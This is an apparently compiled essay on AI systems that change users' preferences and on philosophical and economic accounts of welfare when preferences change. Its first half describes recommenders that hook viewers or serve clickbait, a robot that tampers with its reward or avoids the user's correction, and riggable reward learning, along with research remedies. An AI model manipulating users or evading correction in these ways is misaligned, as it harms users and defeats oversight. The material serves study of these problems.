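The theorem covers only permanent changes, so it doesn't apply to Bob, who returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. It also doesn't specify how long the horizon must be before the system gains from influence, and that horizon could be longer than any developer would use. Nor does it establish what happens when the changed person gives lower rewards.

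### Clickbait and the myopic objective

If long horizons are the problem, a developer could make the system ignore the future. Under the myopic objective, the system considers only the current step and maximises the reward the user gives it at that step:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{at each step } t$$

This system would leave natural Bob alone, because it ignores later rewards. But if it started after Bob's conversion, it would keep showing him the videos. Ignoring the future also makes a system less capable. For example, a myopic tutor would never set a dull exercise that helps the student only next week.

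Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show that even a myopic system can have an influence incentive. Suppose that a reader rates articles as follows, that clickbait leaves the reader disillusioned, and that one ordinary article restores their trust:

| | Ordinary news | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting reader | 8 | 10 |
| Disillusioned reader | 4 | 2 |

The myopic system shows the reader clickbait when they are trusting, ordinary news when they are disillusioned, and clickbait again once their trust has returned. Its rewards alternate between 10 and 4, averaging 7, whereas showing only ordinary news would have earned 8 every time. Relative to a baseline of ordinary news, the system has influenced the reader and lost reward by doing so.

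Looking two steps ahead corrects this. Clickbait followed by news earns 14, while news followed by clickbait earns 18, so the system starts with news. Its next choice depends on what "horizon" means. If the interaction ends after two steps, the system finishes with clickbait, because no later step remains in which that could reduce its reward. If the system makes a new two-step plan at every step, it never reaches the last step of a plan and keeps showing news.

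A short planning horizon removes influence that benefits the system only later, but not influence that benefits it immediately. Flattery, for example, can win a chatbot the user's approval in a single reply.

### How a short-sighted system can acquire a long horizon

It isn't always obvious whether a system is myopic. Many recommenders choose one item at a time, but base each choice on its predicted effect on a long-term measure. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube was doing this in 2016, and the measure was the total time a user spent watching in a session. They argue that repeatedly retraining such a system can amount to reinforcement learning with a long horizon.

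Suppose each session consists of three videos, and each video is either a comedy clip or an episode of a drama serial. Anyone who has just watched an episode is following the serial, and anyone who has just watched comedy is not. The average number of minutes watched is:

| | Comedy | Drama |
|---|---|---|
| Not following the serial | 5 | 2 |
| Following the serial | 3 | 12 |

At first, the recommender nearly always shows comedy, with an occasional drama episode as an experiment. The developers train a model on this data to predict how long the whole session will last after each recommendation. For a new viewer, starting with comedy gives 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 minutes. Starting with drama gives only 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, because the recommender goes back to comedy afterwards. For viewers who already follow the serial, drama gives 12 + 3 + 5 = 20 minutes and comedy gives 13. The updated recommender therefore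 shows drama only to people who already follow it.

The developers then retrain the model on data from the updated recommender. When a new viewer happens to see an episode first, the recommender follows it with more episodes and the session lasts 2 + 12 + 12 = 26 minutes, so drama becomes the best first recommendation for everyone. After two rounds of retraining, the system gets new viewers hooked on the serial, although it has only chosen the next video with the highest prediction.

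In reinforcement learning, this procedure is called policy iteration. Each round estimates the long-term results of the current policy and then uses those estimates to improve the policy. If the estimates are accurate enough, the process converges on the policy that is best over the whole period the measure covers. The system's effective horizon is therefore the longest period that any of its measures covers, which here is the session.

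Real recommenders may influence users much less than this. Carroll and colleagues point out that long-term effects are hard to predict, that users and content keep changing, and that platforms often re-rank recommendations to add variety. They leave open how much these factors reduce the influence.

Changing the training method can also reveal a hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues tested population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Even if each learner is myopic, the selection depends on results over a longer period, so a learner that happens to make its own future task easier is more likely to be copied.

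In one test, a learner has to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable from then on, and so easier to predict. With ordinary training, learners predicted zero, as intended. With population-based training added, they often made the inaccurate prediction that made their later task easier. In a simulated news recommender, the same method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

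Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through several copies of the environment, so that a learner that changes one set of users moves on before it can benefit. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated recommender. The simulation shows that a developer can't rule out influence on users just by making each learner short-sighted. It can't show how common the problem is, because it was built so that recommendations changed users.

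### Tampering with the user's feedback

Other researchers have tried to design objectives under which a system gains nothing from influence at any horizon. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) study systems that can affect their own reward functions. One way is feedback tampering, in which the system influences the feedback that trains its reward function.

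In one example, a robot pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds, but the robot's reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the robot passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. The robot can also step on two tiles that reverse the rewards for rocks and diamonds. A standard reinforcement learner makes both rewarding and then collects everything.

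One solution is to have the robot evaluate its plans with its current reward function, so that it has no reason to give itself a new one that is easier to satisfy. But this can cause another form of lock-in. If the robot takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its later actions, it will avoid the user, because the user's correction would stop it from collecting rocks.

Everitt and colleagues prevent this by having the robot plan as though its current reward function would also control all its later actions. The plan then ignores possible corrections, so the robot neither seeks nor avoids them. If the user corrects the reward function, the robot replans with the corrected version. They show that such a robot never benefits from influencing its reward function if the function affects the world only through the robot's actions and rewards depend on the state of the world,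 not on later versions of the function.

The first of these assumptions is reasonable for a program on a server. It fails if the reward function represents Alice's own preferences, because she acts on them whatever her assistant does. This is why an assistant that scored the result using a man's original preferences still had a reason to make him anxious about dehydration.

### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

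A system that learns its reward function while acting on it faces a related problem. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a system may manipulate the learning process, refuse to learn, or make choices that are worse according to every reward function it is considering. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. The process is unriggable if the system can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy, and uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the world. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the set of possible environments is large enough.

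Suppose an assistant thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer burgers or salads, and burgers are easier to order. It could ask a leading question to which everyone who prefers burgers, and 80 per cent of those who prefer salads, would answer "burgers". If the assistant takes the answer at face value, it has a 90 per cent chance of concluding that Alice prefers burgers, which makes this process riggable.

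An uninfluenceable process would treat the answer as evidence about a preference Alice already had. If she says "burgers", the probability that she prefers them rises only from 50 per cent to 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent. If she says "salads", it falls to zero. Before the assistant asks, the expected probability is 0.9 × 0.5/0.9 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.5, the same as at the start. The assistant can't expect any question to move its estimate towards burgers.

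Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those above, a system that learns in this way has reason to influence the user's feedback only to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but they note that the system might also interrogate the user forcefully. The designer also has to specify how answers relate to preferences, including how people respond to leading questions. If the designer gets this wrong, the system may disregard a genuine correction.

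A more basic difficulty with changing preferences is that the method assumes Alice already had a settled preference before the assistant acted. If she had none and the question created one, the assistant can't correct for its influence by working out what she "really" preferred. It could instead estimate what she would have preferred if it had followed some safe policy, but then the designer has to choose that policy.

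### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from the view that nobody should have to write down which preferences a user ought to have. They divide the state into a robust part and a delicate part, Z. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm. Political beliefs may be an example.

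The method uses a causal diagram, with arrows from each action to the things it affects and from those things to the reward. A system can benefit from controlling a variable Z only if some path of arrows leads from its actions through Z to the reward. Even if such a path exists, the system may not benefit from controlling Z.

Farquhar and colleagues cut these paths in the calculation used to train the system. They score an action by the total reward it would bring if Z developed as it would after a default action. In the serial example, Z is whether the viewer is following the serial, and the default is comedy. Three episodes now score 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, because the reward is calculated as if the viewer had never started following the serial. Three comedy clips still score 15, so the system no longer gains by getting viewers hooked.

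This score can't be measured directly over more than one step, because nobody can show a viewer two episodes and prevent the first from affecting their tastes. The developer has to estimate it with a causal model of how preferences change, and the estimate is only as accurate as that model.

### Why removing the incentive does not prevent the influence

A path-specific objective removes the reward for changing Z, but the system may still change Z as a side effect. Take the clickbait example again, with the reader's trust as the delicate state and ordinary news as the default. The system scores every article as though the reader still trusted it, so clickbait earns 10 each time and news earns 8, and the best policy is to show clickbait at every step. In reality, the reader becomes disillusioned after the first article and rates each of the rest at 2.

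An ordinary system with a long horizon would have avoided this because it would have accounted for losing the reader's trust. In removing the system's incentive to change the reader, the designer also removed its incentive to avoid harming them.

Farquhar and colleagues recognise that their method can still have side effects. It is safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are exposed to influences in many directions. But proving that a state is stable remains an open problem. Carroll and colleagues doubt that many real domains are stable, citing Farquhar and colleagues' own simulated recommender as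 evidence, and therefore include side effects in their definition of an influence incentive.

A designer could go further and reward the system for keeping users' preferences as they are. Krueger and colleagues warn against this because people should be able to change their minds when they meet good arguments or new evidence. A system with no incentive to change or preserve preferences would at least not resist such changes.

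Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the amount of influence instead. They would measure the distance between a person's preferences before and after a shift, and limit it both per step and over the whole interaction. If the limits were 0.05 per step and 0.3 in total, a system would have to stop after six shifts of the maximum size. The limits apply to side effects as well as to influence that the objective rewards, so they could restrict the clickbait that a path-specific objective allows.

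But distance alone doesn't distinguish a good change from a bad one. Losing the patience to read a long book could be as large a shift as gaining it. The right limit also depends on the person, since a teenager's preferences would change quickly even without the system. Kanwal and Tran are most concerned about large or rapid shifts that leave someone worse off. To identify those, a designer needs an account of what makes someone better or worse off when the preferences used to judge this have changed.

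## What is good for a person whose preferences change?

Philosophers usually divide theories of welfare into three kinds. On mental-state theories, a person is well off to the extent that she has certain experiences, such as pleasure. On preference-satisfaction theories, she is well off to the extent that she gets what she prefers, whether or not she feels satisfied. On objective-list theories, she is well off to the extent that she has goods such as health, education and friendship, whatever she happens to want. Economists often rely on preference-satisfaction theories, and Fumagalli (2025) defends a version in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Changing preferences cause the most trouble for these theories, because the standard of a person's welfare changes when her preferences do.

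In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes wondering for more than ten years whether to adopt a child. He now values time with his friends, and as a parent he would have less of it. But he has watched friends become parents and come to value time with their children more than time with him. If he adopted, his values might change in the same way, and might then fit a parent's life better than his present values do.

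Suppose Alice faces this choice. The table shows how strongly she would favour each life. We assume for now that all the numbers are on one scale.

| | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| Alice now | 4 | 6 |
| Alice later, as a parent | 8 | 3 |
| Alice later, without a child | 4 | 6 |

Whatever she decides, she will be glad of it afterwards. So her later approval can't tell her which life would be better for her.

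### Present preferences, and preferences while they last

If only Alice's present preferences count, she shouldn't adopt. The case for this view is that she has to decide based on what she values, and she can't be moved by values she doesn't have. Parfit discusses such a view in *Reasons and Persons* as the present-aim theory. But he treats it as a theory of what it is rational to do, and it is less plausible as a theory of what is good for someone.

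Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love such a trip now but probably won't at ninety. If we count only his present taste for thrills, the trip is good for him even if it makes him miserable. A defender of this view could reply that Erik also now prefers that his older self enjoy himself. Counting that preference gives the right answer for Erik, but only because he happens to care about being ninety. The view still implies that a miserable old age isn't bad for someone who doesn't care about it beforehand.

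Another view is that a preference counts only while the person holds it. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that a life should be judged by how you feel about it when you are leading it. As a parent, Alice would rate a parent's life at 8. Without a child, she would rate her life at 6. So adopting is better for her. As a parent she would rate the childless life at only 3, but that rating doesn't count because she wouldn't be living that life.

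In Bykvist's own, harder example, you know that if you marry, you will prefer being single, and that if you stay single, you will prefer being married. Suppose that when married you would rate married life at 1 and single life at 2, and that when single you would rate single life at −1 and married life at 1. On Bykvist's view you should still marry, because you would rate your life at 1 if you married and at −1 if you stayed single.

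The same numbers show why a theory has to choose which attitudes to count. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist warns that a theory can be incoherent if it uses our preferences to determine what is better for us and our desires to determine what is good for us. Once you are married, you prefer single life, so single life is better for you. But you want the married life you have, so it is good for you, and you would dislike single life if you were leading it, so it is bad for you. A life that is bad for you would then be better for you than one that is good for you.

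Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, applies the idea to different periods of one life. The example comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young person prefers an adventurous youth to a quiet old age, and later prefers the quiet old age:

| | Towards youth | Towards old age |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude held in youth | 4 | 1 |
| Attitude held in old age | 1 | 2 |

Bykvist compares the 4 with the 2 and concludes that youth was the better time. He calls this view diagonalism because the two numbers lie on the table's diagonal. If we instead ranked the two periods separately by the preferences held in each, we would have no answer to whether this person's life had got better or worse. Diagonalism also fits the common thought that a time can't be good for you if you feel no enthusiasm for it while you live through it.

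Diagonalism uses the same numbers as real-time reward, but it need not approve of turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because Bykvist assumes that the attitudes he compares are equally informed, rational and autonomous. Some changes that meet this condition are still awkward for his view. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who has a novel in mind that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and the finished novel would then disappoint her. If she would favour her life less as a result, diagonalism implies that her improved literary judgement is a reason not to write the novel.

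### Do past preferences count?

In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) describes the most prudent life as one in which a person always acts so as to coordinate and satisfy past, present and future desires as well as possible. On this view, if Alice longed for a child when she was in her twenties but no longer wants one, her old longing is still a reason to adopt.

Pettigrew gives the example of Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band but has completely lost interest and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join their new band and a university offers her a place. Most people would resist giving weight to her old preference here, because it would be strange for her to join the band for the sake of her past self.

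Parfit explains part of this by noting that we want many things only on condition that we still want them when the time comes. Alice may want to swim this evening, but only if she still feels like it then. Someone who loses such a desire no longer has a reason to satisfy it. Other desires have no such condition. The would-be poet wanted to write whether or not he would later want to, and Blandine may have wanted a life in music in the same way.

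Anyone who dismisses these desires because the person no longer has them must explain why future desires should count. Alice doesn't yet have a parent's preferences, but most people think she should take them into account. The best reply is that a future preference can still be satisfied while the person has it, whereas it is too late for Alice to have a child in her twenties, when she wanted one.

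Dorsey argues in *Prudence and past selves* (2018) that a person can benefit her past selves in at least two ways, and that traditional accounts of prudence can't easily accommodate this. These accounts require us to give our present and future equal importance, but what they require for the past is much less clear. Suppose Alice spent ten years saving for a child. Her saving will achieve its purpose only if she adopts. This seems to matter a little, but few people would think it a good enough reason for her to become a parent against her present and future wishes.

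### Informed preferences

Alice's preference for staying childless may rest on a mistake, such as believing that parents never see their friends. Fumagalli separates three versions of the preference-satisfaction theory by how they treat such mistakes. The actual version counts whatever she prefers. The ideal version counts what she would prefer with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Fumagalli defends the informed version, which counts preferences she can form from accurate information and careful judgement, even if her information is incomplete and the preferences are partly inconsistent.

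A well-known weakness of the ideal version is that a fully informed Alice might be so unlike the real Alice that it is hard to see why her wishes should settle what is good for the real one. The informed version requires less information, and how much is enough can vary with the person and the choice. Fumagalli also denies that this version needs the inner rational agent that Infante and colleagues criticise, because its conditions concern the content of preferences and not the psychological process behind them. Where someone's choices still vary after we exclude demonstrable mistakes, he accepts a range of informed preferences instead of a single one.

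Appealing to informed preferences helps Alice if one of her preferences depends on ignorance. But Bykvist points out that informed preferences can change too, since what a person would care about if she knew all the facts depends on what kind of person she is. Alice now and Alice as a parent could agree on every fact about sleep, money and friendship and still rank the two lives differently. A theorist could remove the conflict by defining an ideal preference as a preference for whatever is truly valuable. But as Bykvist says, Alice's attitudes would then play no part in determining what is good for her.

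### Transformative experiences

Some of the relevant information may also be impossible to get in advance. L. A. Paul argues that this is true of parenthood, and Villiger (2026) sets out the argument in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*. To choose rationally, Alice must compare the expected value of adopting with that of not adopting. The value of adopting depends partly on what it is like to be a parent, which she can learn only by becoming one. So she can't know the expected value of adopting, and she can't use standard decision theory to work out whether it is rational to adopt or to decline.

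If Alice becomes a parent, she will learn what being one is like, which Paul calls an epistemic transformation. Parenthood may also transform her personally, so that she comes to prefer a game night at home to a party. Even if she could foresee this, decision theory wouldn't specify how much weight to give her future preferences.

Villiger raises several difficulties with the reply that Alice can ask parents, or read studies of how parenthood affects people's satisfaction with life. If a friend says that being a parent has a value of 40 for him, Alice can't interpret the number unless they can match at least two points on their scales, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit requires two fixed points. Ratings in words, from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently, and how much they like an outcome is only part of its value.

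These difficulties make testimony imprecise, but it still has some value. If nine in ten people much like Alice were miserable as parents, she would have a good reason to hesitate.

Paul also objects that, even if the predictions were accurate, a choice based on other people's reports would alienate Alice from her own decision, because the values behind it are not hers. She would still be alienated from her future self too, since knowing that she will value game nights doesn't make her feel closer to that self.

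Basing the prediction on Alice's own data does not solve the first problem. Bioethicists have proposed a system that would read a patient's emails and posts to predict which treatment the patient would want. A similar system could note how often Alice watches videos of babies. Villiger replies that this viewing data predicts nothing without a generalisation, such as that people who watch more of these videos value parenthood more, and that the generalisation comes from other people. A generalisation from Alice's own past could avoid that, but none of her past choices was about being a parent. The prediction therefore uses either other people's values about parenthood or Alice's values about something else.

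Paul suggests that Alice should ask whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. Alice can answer this question now. But this approach bases the decision on her present curiosity, and she could strongly want to find out and still hate what she finds.

Paul's argument is about what Alice can know when she chooses, so one of the lives could still be better for her. Diagonalism compares how she would feel about each life while living it, which doesn't require her to understand a parent's life beforehand. There can be facts about how she would feel even if nobody can predict them.

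### Preferences about which preferences to have

Alice may also care whether she becomes someone who would rather stay at home. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while the person's preferences stay the same, from extended preferences, which rank combinations of a situation and a set of preferences. Extended preferences therefore include the meta-preferences described earlier, as well as how much a person would give up to keep or lose a preference.

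Two people with the same limited preferences can differ in their extended ones. Voorhoeve describes two gourmets who enjoy exactly the same dishes, but only one of them would happily give up his taste for food to gain a taste for music.

Voorhoeve argues that a preference theory of welfare should use extended preferences, because caring about one's own values is part of any serious commitment. Someone who loves a partner wants to go on loving them. A person who didn't mind which values he had, or who wanted only the ones easiest to satisfy, couldn't be committed to anyone or anything. Parfit gives an example that supports this, in which someone offers to make you addicted to a harmless drug that gives no pleasure and to supply it free for life. Every morning you would have a very strong desire for the drug and would satisfy it. Few people think this would make their lives better, plausibly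 because they don't want to have the desire.

But extended preferences can change too. Voorhoeve describes a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's values. Each number below shows how well a combination satisfies his extended preferences, from 0 for the worst possible combination to 1 for the best. The 0.8 means he would be indifferent between his present life and a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the best combination and a 20 per cent chance of the worst.

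| | Rated with an artist's preferences | Rated with a banker's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Struggling artist with an artist's preferences | 0.8 | |
| Successful banker with a banker's preferences | 0.3 | 1 |

If we judge each life by the preferences he would have in it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. Helping him stay an artist then counts as worth less to him than helping him become a banker, although he now wants above all to remain an artist. If we judge both lives by the preferences he has now, becoming a banker lowers his welfare to 0.3. But if we still used those preferences after he had changed, we would have to say that turning him back into a poor artist would benefit him, even though he is delighted with his life as a banker.

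A compromise has both problems. Suppose we weight each set of preferences by how long he holds it. If he spent thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker, evening classes in art appreciation would still count as good for him, though he no longer sees any point in them.

Much depends on what Alice now thinks of a parent's values. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness above everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity. If Alice similarly hopes to become more attached to home, her present and future selves can both approve of the change. If she dreads the change, she faces Voorhoeve's dilemma in full. The dilemma wouldn't arise if she cared only about pleasure, because she could compare the two lives by that same standard even though parenthood would change what pleased her.

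### Adaptive preferences

Voorhoeve sets aside changes that result from coercion, oppression or an unduly limited environment. Suppose Alice does want a child, but the adoption agency turns her down, and after a few years she finds she prefers life without one.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox and the grapes, made such cases central to the debate. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it adjusts to the available options without the person intending it, unlike a preference someone deliberately develops for what they can have. If satisfying adaptive preferences always counted in full, an agency could make up for refusing people just by waiting until they stopped wanting children.

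Amartya Sen points out that people who have lived in poverty for a long time may expect little and be content with it. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016), in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, mention these "happy peasants" as an objection to measuring welfare by reported happiness. Such contentment is real, but it is poor evidence that a person lacks nothing important.

Donald Bruckner's "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences" (2009) argues that philosophers have been too quick to dismiss all such preferences. Everyone's options are limited, and it is often sensible to give up an impossible aim for a possible one. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by how the person appraises them. Alice might recognise that the refusal started the change and still stand by the life she now prefers, whereas the fox, if he were honest with himself, would probably admit that he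 still wants the grapes.

This seems right about Alice, who can remember wanting a child and compare the two outlooks. The test is less reliable for someone who has been taught since childhood that she deserves little, because her appraisal may have adapted along with her preference. She might sincerely endorse her low expectations, so to conclude that she is badly off, we need a standard other than what she wants or approves of.

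### Welfare without preference satisfaction

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, defend an "evidential" account, on which preferences are often good evidence of what benefits a person, but welfare is not preference satisfaction. People sometimes prefer things for other people's sake, and false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them.

The philosopher Richard Kraut goes further and doubts that even a rational, informed and reflective preference can make something good for a person. If loving a child is good for Alice, that is presumably because of what the love is like. On Kraut's view, the love would still be good for her if a miracle removed her wish for it and left everything else in her life the same. Fumagalli replies that an informed-preference theorist can also count love and health as goods, so long as they are good because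 they satisfy informed preferences. The two positions lead to much the same recommendations while Alice's preferences stay the same. They differ when she stops wanting something, because on Fumagalli's theory it may then stop being good for her.

Voorhoeve suggests judging welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise as important. The list might include health, leisure, wealth, job satisfaction, family and friends, and success in one's main endeavours. He would also include the conditions that allow people to keep or develop the values they want to have. The usual objection is that judging everyone by the same list, with the same weights, fails to respect each person's own view of her good. Voorhoeve replies that no preference-based measure fully respects that view either if extended preferences can change.

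That is a good argument for using a list as a public standard, which is how Voorhoeve wants to use it. The list is less helpful to Alice, because as a parent she would have more family life and less leisure, and we can't use it to rank the two lives without weights. If we take the weights from her preferences, the weights will change when she adopts.

Sen's capability approach is based on what a person is able to do and be, so it counts her freedom to choose between lives as well as the life she ends up with. On this view, the refused Alice has clearly lost a valuable option, even if she no longer wants it. The approach also explains what is wrong with the situation of the contented poor. But Mattauch and Hepburn argue that it still needs a way to weigh capabilities against one another. Using the same weights for everyone is open to the charge of paternalism, while using each person's own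 weights brings back the problem of changing preferences. Martha Nussbaum's version avoids this problem by listing basic capabilities without adding them up, but it offers little guidance when one has to be traded for another.

Mental-state theories do better on this point, since they let Alice compare both lives by how she would feel in them. But measuring happiness brings back part of the problem. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) notes that institutions may shape people's aspirations as well as their circumstances. If parenthood raised Alice's standards for a good life, she could report less satisfaction without being less happy from day to day.

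### When a policy changes people's tastes

Economists face the same problem on a larger scale, because they usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, and the policy itself can affect those preferences. They call such preferences "endogenous". Carroll and colleagues know of no economist who examined changing tastes and welfare in depth before John Harsanyi in 1953. Most others avoided the subject, some because they thought the formation of tastes lay outside economics, and some because they thought that tastes didn't really change or that models worked better if they assumed so. Hargreaves Heap, in *What to Do about Preference Change*, still calls the subject a "blind spot" for economics.

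Mattauch and Hepburn give the example of a planner choosing between two low-carbon transport systems for a new district, one based on electric cars and the other on public transport, walking and cycling. There is some evidence that cities shape such tastes, since people who move from a city with good public transport to a car-dependent one tend to own fewer cars. Suppose most residents would prefer whichever system they had lived with for ten years. The planner then can't find the better system by asking which one people will prefer. Nor can she stay neutral by doing nothing, because the existing system also shapes people's tastes.

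The estimated cost of a policy can also depend on whether it is measured by people's old or new tastes. Suppose a tax leads Alice to give up a weekly steak that she values at 10 euros more than the vegetarian alternative. By her old tastes, she loses 10 euros a week. If she comes to like both meals equally, she loses nothing by her new tastes. Mattauch, Hepburn and colleagues point out in *The economics of climate change with endogenous preferences* that earlier campaigns against smoking and drink-driving succeeded partly because people's preferences changed. Economists have several precise methods for judging welfare in such cases, but according to VoxEU's *For climate economics, preferences can and should be treated as endogenous*, these methods reach different conclusions.

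One possible solution is to look for deeper preferences that the policy doesn't change. Residents may want comfort, reliability and privacy whichever system they have. Mattauch and Hepburn find this approach attractive but think such preferences are hard to identify and too general to determine how to build a district. These preferences may also change over several decades. Alice's wish for love and companionship is similarly too general to determine which life is better for her, because she could fulfil it in either.

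*Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) explains why another popular method, picking out the preference that fits best with a person's other attitudes, fails for large changes. The method works for someone who takes cake in the cafeteria but regrets it when training for a marathon, because moving the cake doesn't affect his plan to run. A bigger intervention can change the other attitudes as well. Many residents of Ljubljana protested against a plan to close the city centre to cars, but they largely approved once it was done. They may have learned that the shops would survive. They may also have come to care more about being outdoors and less about getting around quickly, in which case their earlier and later preferences would each fit well with the attitudes they had at the time. Parenthood is also a large change, since it could alter Alice's attitudes to work,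 risk and friendship along with her wish for a child.

The article proposes treating a person's preference as a range instead of looking for the true preference. Suppose Simon has two tickets for a football match. He would sell them for 20 euros when thinking about his career and for 30 when thinking about the game. He would ask for 100 if he wrongly believed they were for seats, but we can exclude that figure because it rests on a mistake. Using the tickets is then worth between 20 and 30 euros to him, so getting such tickets for 10 euros would clearly be good for him.

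Sometimes the range is too wide to give an answer. In another example, an energy-efficient appliance has an even chance of saving its owner 1,500 euros or costing her 1,000. If she gives losses twice the weight of gains, it is worth 0.5 × 1,500 − 0.5 × 2,000 = −250 euros to her. If she weights them equally, it is worth 250. A law that makes everyone buy the appliance may change which weighting she uses, because the gamble becomes the normal situation. The article then turns to the evidential account, which treats preferences only as evidence of welfare and so lets economists add other evidence, such as a trial that measures how buyers fare. But economists may use this evidence only to select a value within the range, so that policymakers can't impose something that people wouldn't choose under any acceptable conditions.

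The proposal gives sensible results when the range comes from small shifts of attention, as with Simon. It is less convincing when a person holds firm preferences that differ over time. Alice has a firm preference about having children now, and would have a different firm preference as a parent. The article admits that calling these one imprecise preference is a reframing, and justifies it as useful. The limits are also only as good as the rule for excluding suspect conditions. If a policy changes tastes through repetition, without causing any false belief, the new tastes widen the range and so allow more of what the policy's designers might want to do.

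In the first table, adopting is worth −2 to Alice as she is now and 5 to the parent she might become. We could treat these numbers as a range, and use other evidence to decide within it, if a point meant the same in both valuations. We have not yet established that it does, whereas the appliance owner's two valuations are both in euros.

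## Can the preferences of different selves be weighed against one another?

Suppose that, compared with staying childless, adopting a child has a utility of −2 for Alice as she is now and 5 for the parent she might become, where utility measures how strongly a self wants something. Pettigrew argues that people should make such decisions by weighing these utilities against each other. He treats a person's past, present and future selves as members of a group, and his "Aggregate Utility Solution" values each outcome at a weighted average of the utilities they assign to it.

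Only the selves who would exist in a life rate it. If Alice adopts, her present self rates her life at 4 and the parent she becomes rates it at 8. If she doesn't adopt, her present and later selves both rate her life at 6. Let w be the weight of her present self and 1 − w the weight of her later one. Adopting is then worth 4w + 8(1 − w), or 8 − 4w, so she should adopt if w is below 0.5.

The general rule also allows for uncertainty:

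$$V(a)=\sum_s P_a(s)\sum_i \alpha_{s,i}\,U_{s,i}(s)$$

Here $s$ is one complete course that Alice's life could take, including any changes in her values. $P_a(s)$ is the probability she now gives $s$ if she chooses option $a$. $U_{s,i}(s)$ is how highly her self at time $i$ in $s$ would rate $s$, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is that self's weight. The weights within each $s$ add up to 1.

This partly answers Paul's objection that Alice can't know what parenthood would be worth to her. Suppose she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she would rate it at 8 and a 30 per cent chance that she would rate it at 1. Her later self's expected rating is then 5.9, so adopting is worth less than 6 however her selves are weighted. Paul would doubt that Alice can arrive at such probabilities, but Pettigrew thinks that statistics about other people can justify them.

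### Three rival solutions

One alternative is to deny that values change. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays wants the same thing all week, which is to enjoy what they eat. A friend bringing dessert on Friday should bring chocolate, even if they order it on Monday. By the same reasoning, Alice always wants to get what she endorses at the time, so the self who lives through each moment of her life should be the one to judge it, which is the principle behind real-time reward.

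Pettigrew accepts this for ice cream but not in general. He imagines Chinara, who longs to have written a novel but will stop caring about it once she finishes. She never gets what she wants while she wants it, so the theory implies that she shouldn't write the novel, though writing it seems reasonable. The theory also makes it too easy to give up one's values. It implies that Alice should adopt any new values, as long as her new life would satisfy them slightly better than her current life satisfies her current ones.

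Another alternative relies on meta-preferences. If Alice wishes she were someone who wanted children, perhaps she should adopt. But her meta-preferences may change too, and then she has to decide which of them to follow. Pettigrew also sees no reason why meta-preferences should always take priority. A man who loves reality television and wishes he loved Handel could resolve the conflict by learning to like Handel or by dropping the wish. David Strohmaier, reviewing Pettigrew's book in 2021, suggests that this alternative deserves more than the three pages it gets. The objections leave room for a weaker view, on which meta-preferences get extra weight but aren't decisive.

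The last alternative treats values as beliefs about what is objectively valuable. Alice's present and future selves then disagree about a fact, and she can treat her future opinions as evidence. For this to work in every case, there must be a fact about exactly how much better a life of study is than a life in a band. Pettigrew finds that implausible, though he accepts that some things are objectively better than others.

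### Why use ratings and take their average?

Combining the selves' rankings would avoid the need for a common scale. But the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all three of these conditions: the combined ranking places one option above another whenever every self does, no single self always decides, and the combined ranking of two options depends only on how the selves rank those two.

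Pettigrew would give up the last condition, because the position of other options is a clue to how strong a preference is. The Borda count uses this clue. With five options, it gives 5 points for a first place, 4 for a second and so on, and then averages each option's points. But the clue is unreliable, as his example of two groups of voters shows:

| | First group: A | First group: B | Second group: A | Second group: B |
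|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Voter 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Voter 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In both groups, two voters prefer A and one prefers B. Any method that uses only rankings must therefore treat the groups alike, even though A has the higher average rating in one group and B in the other.

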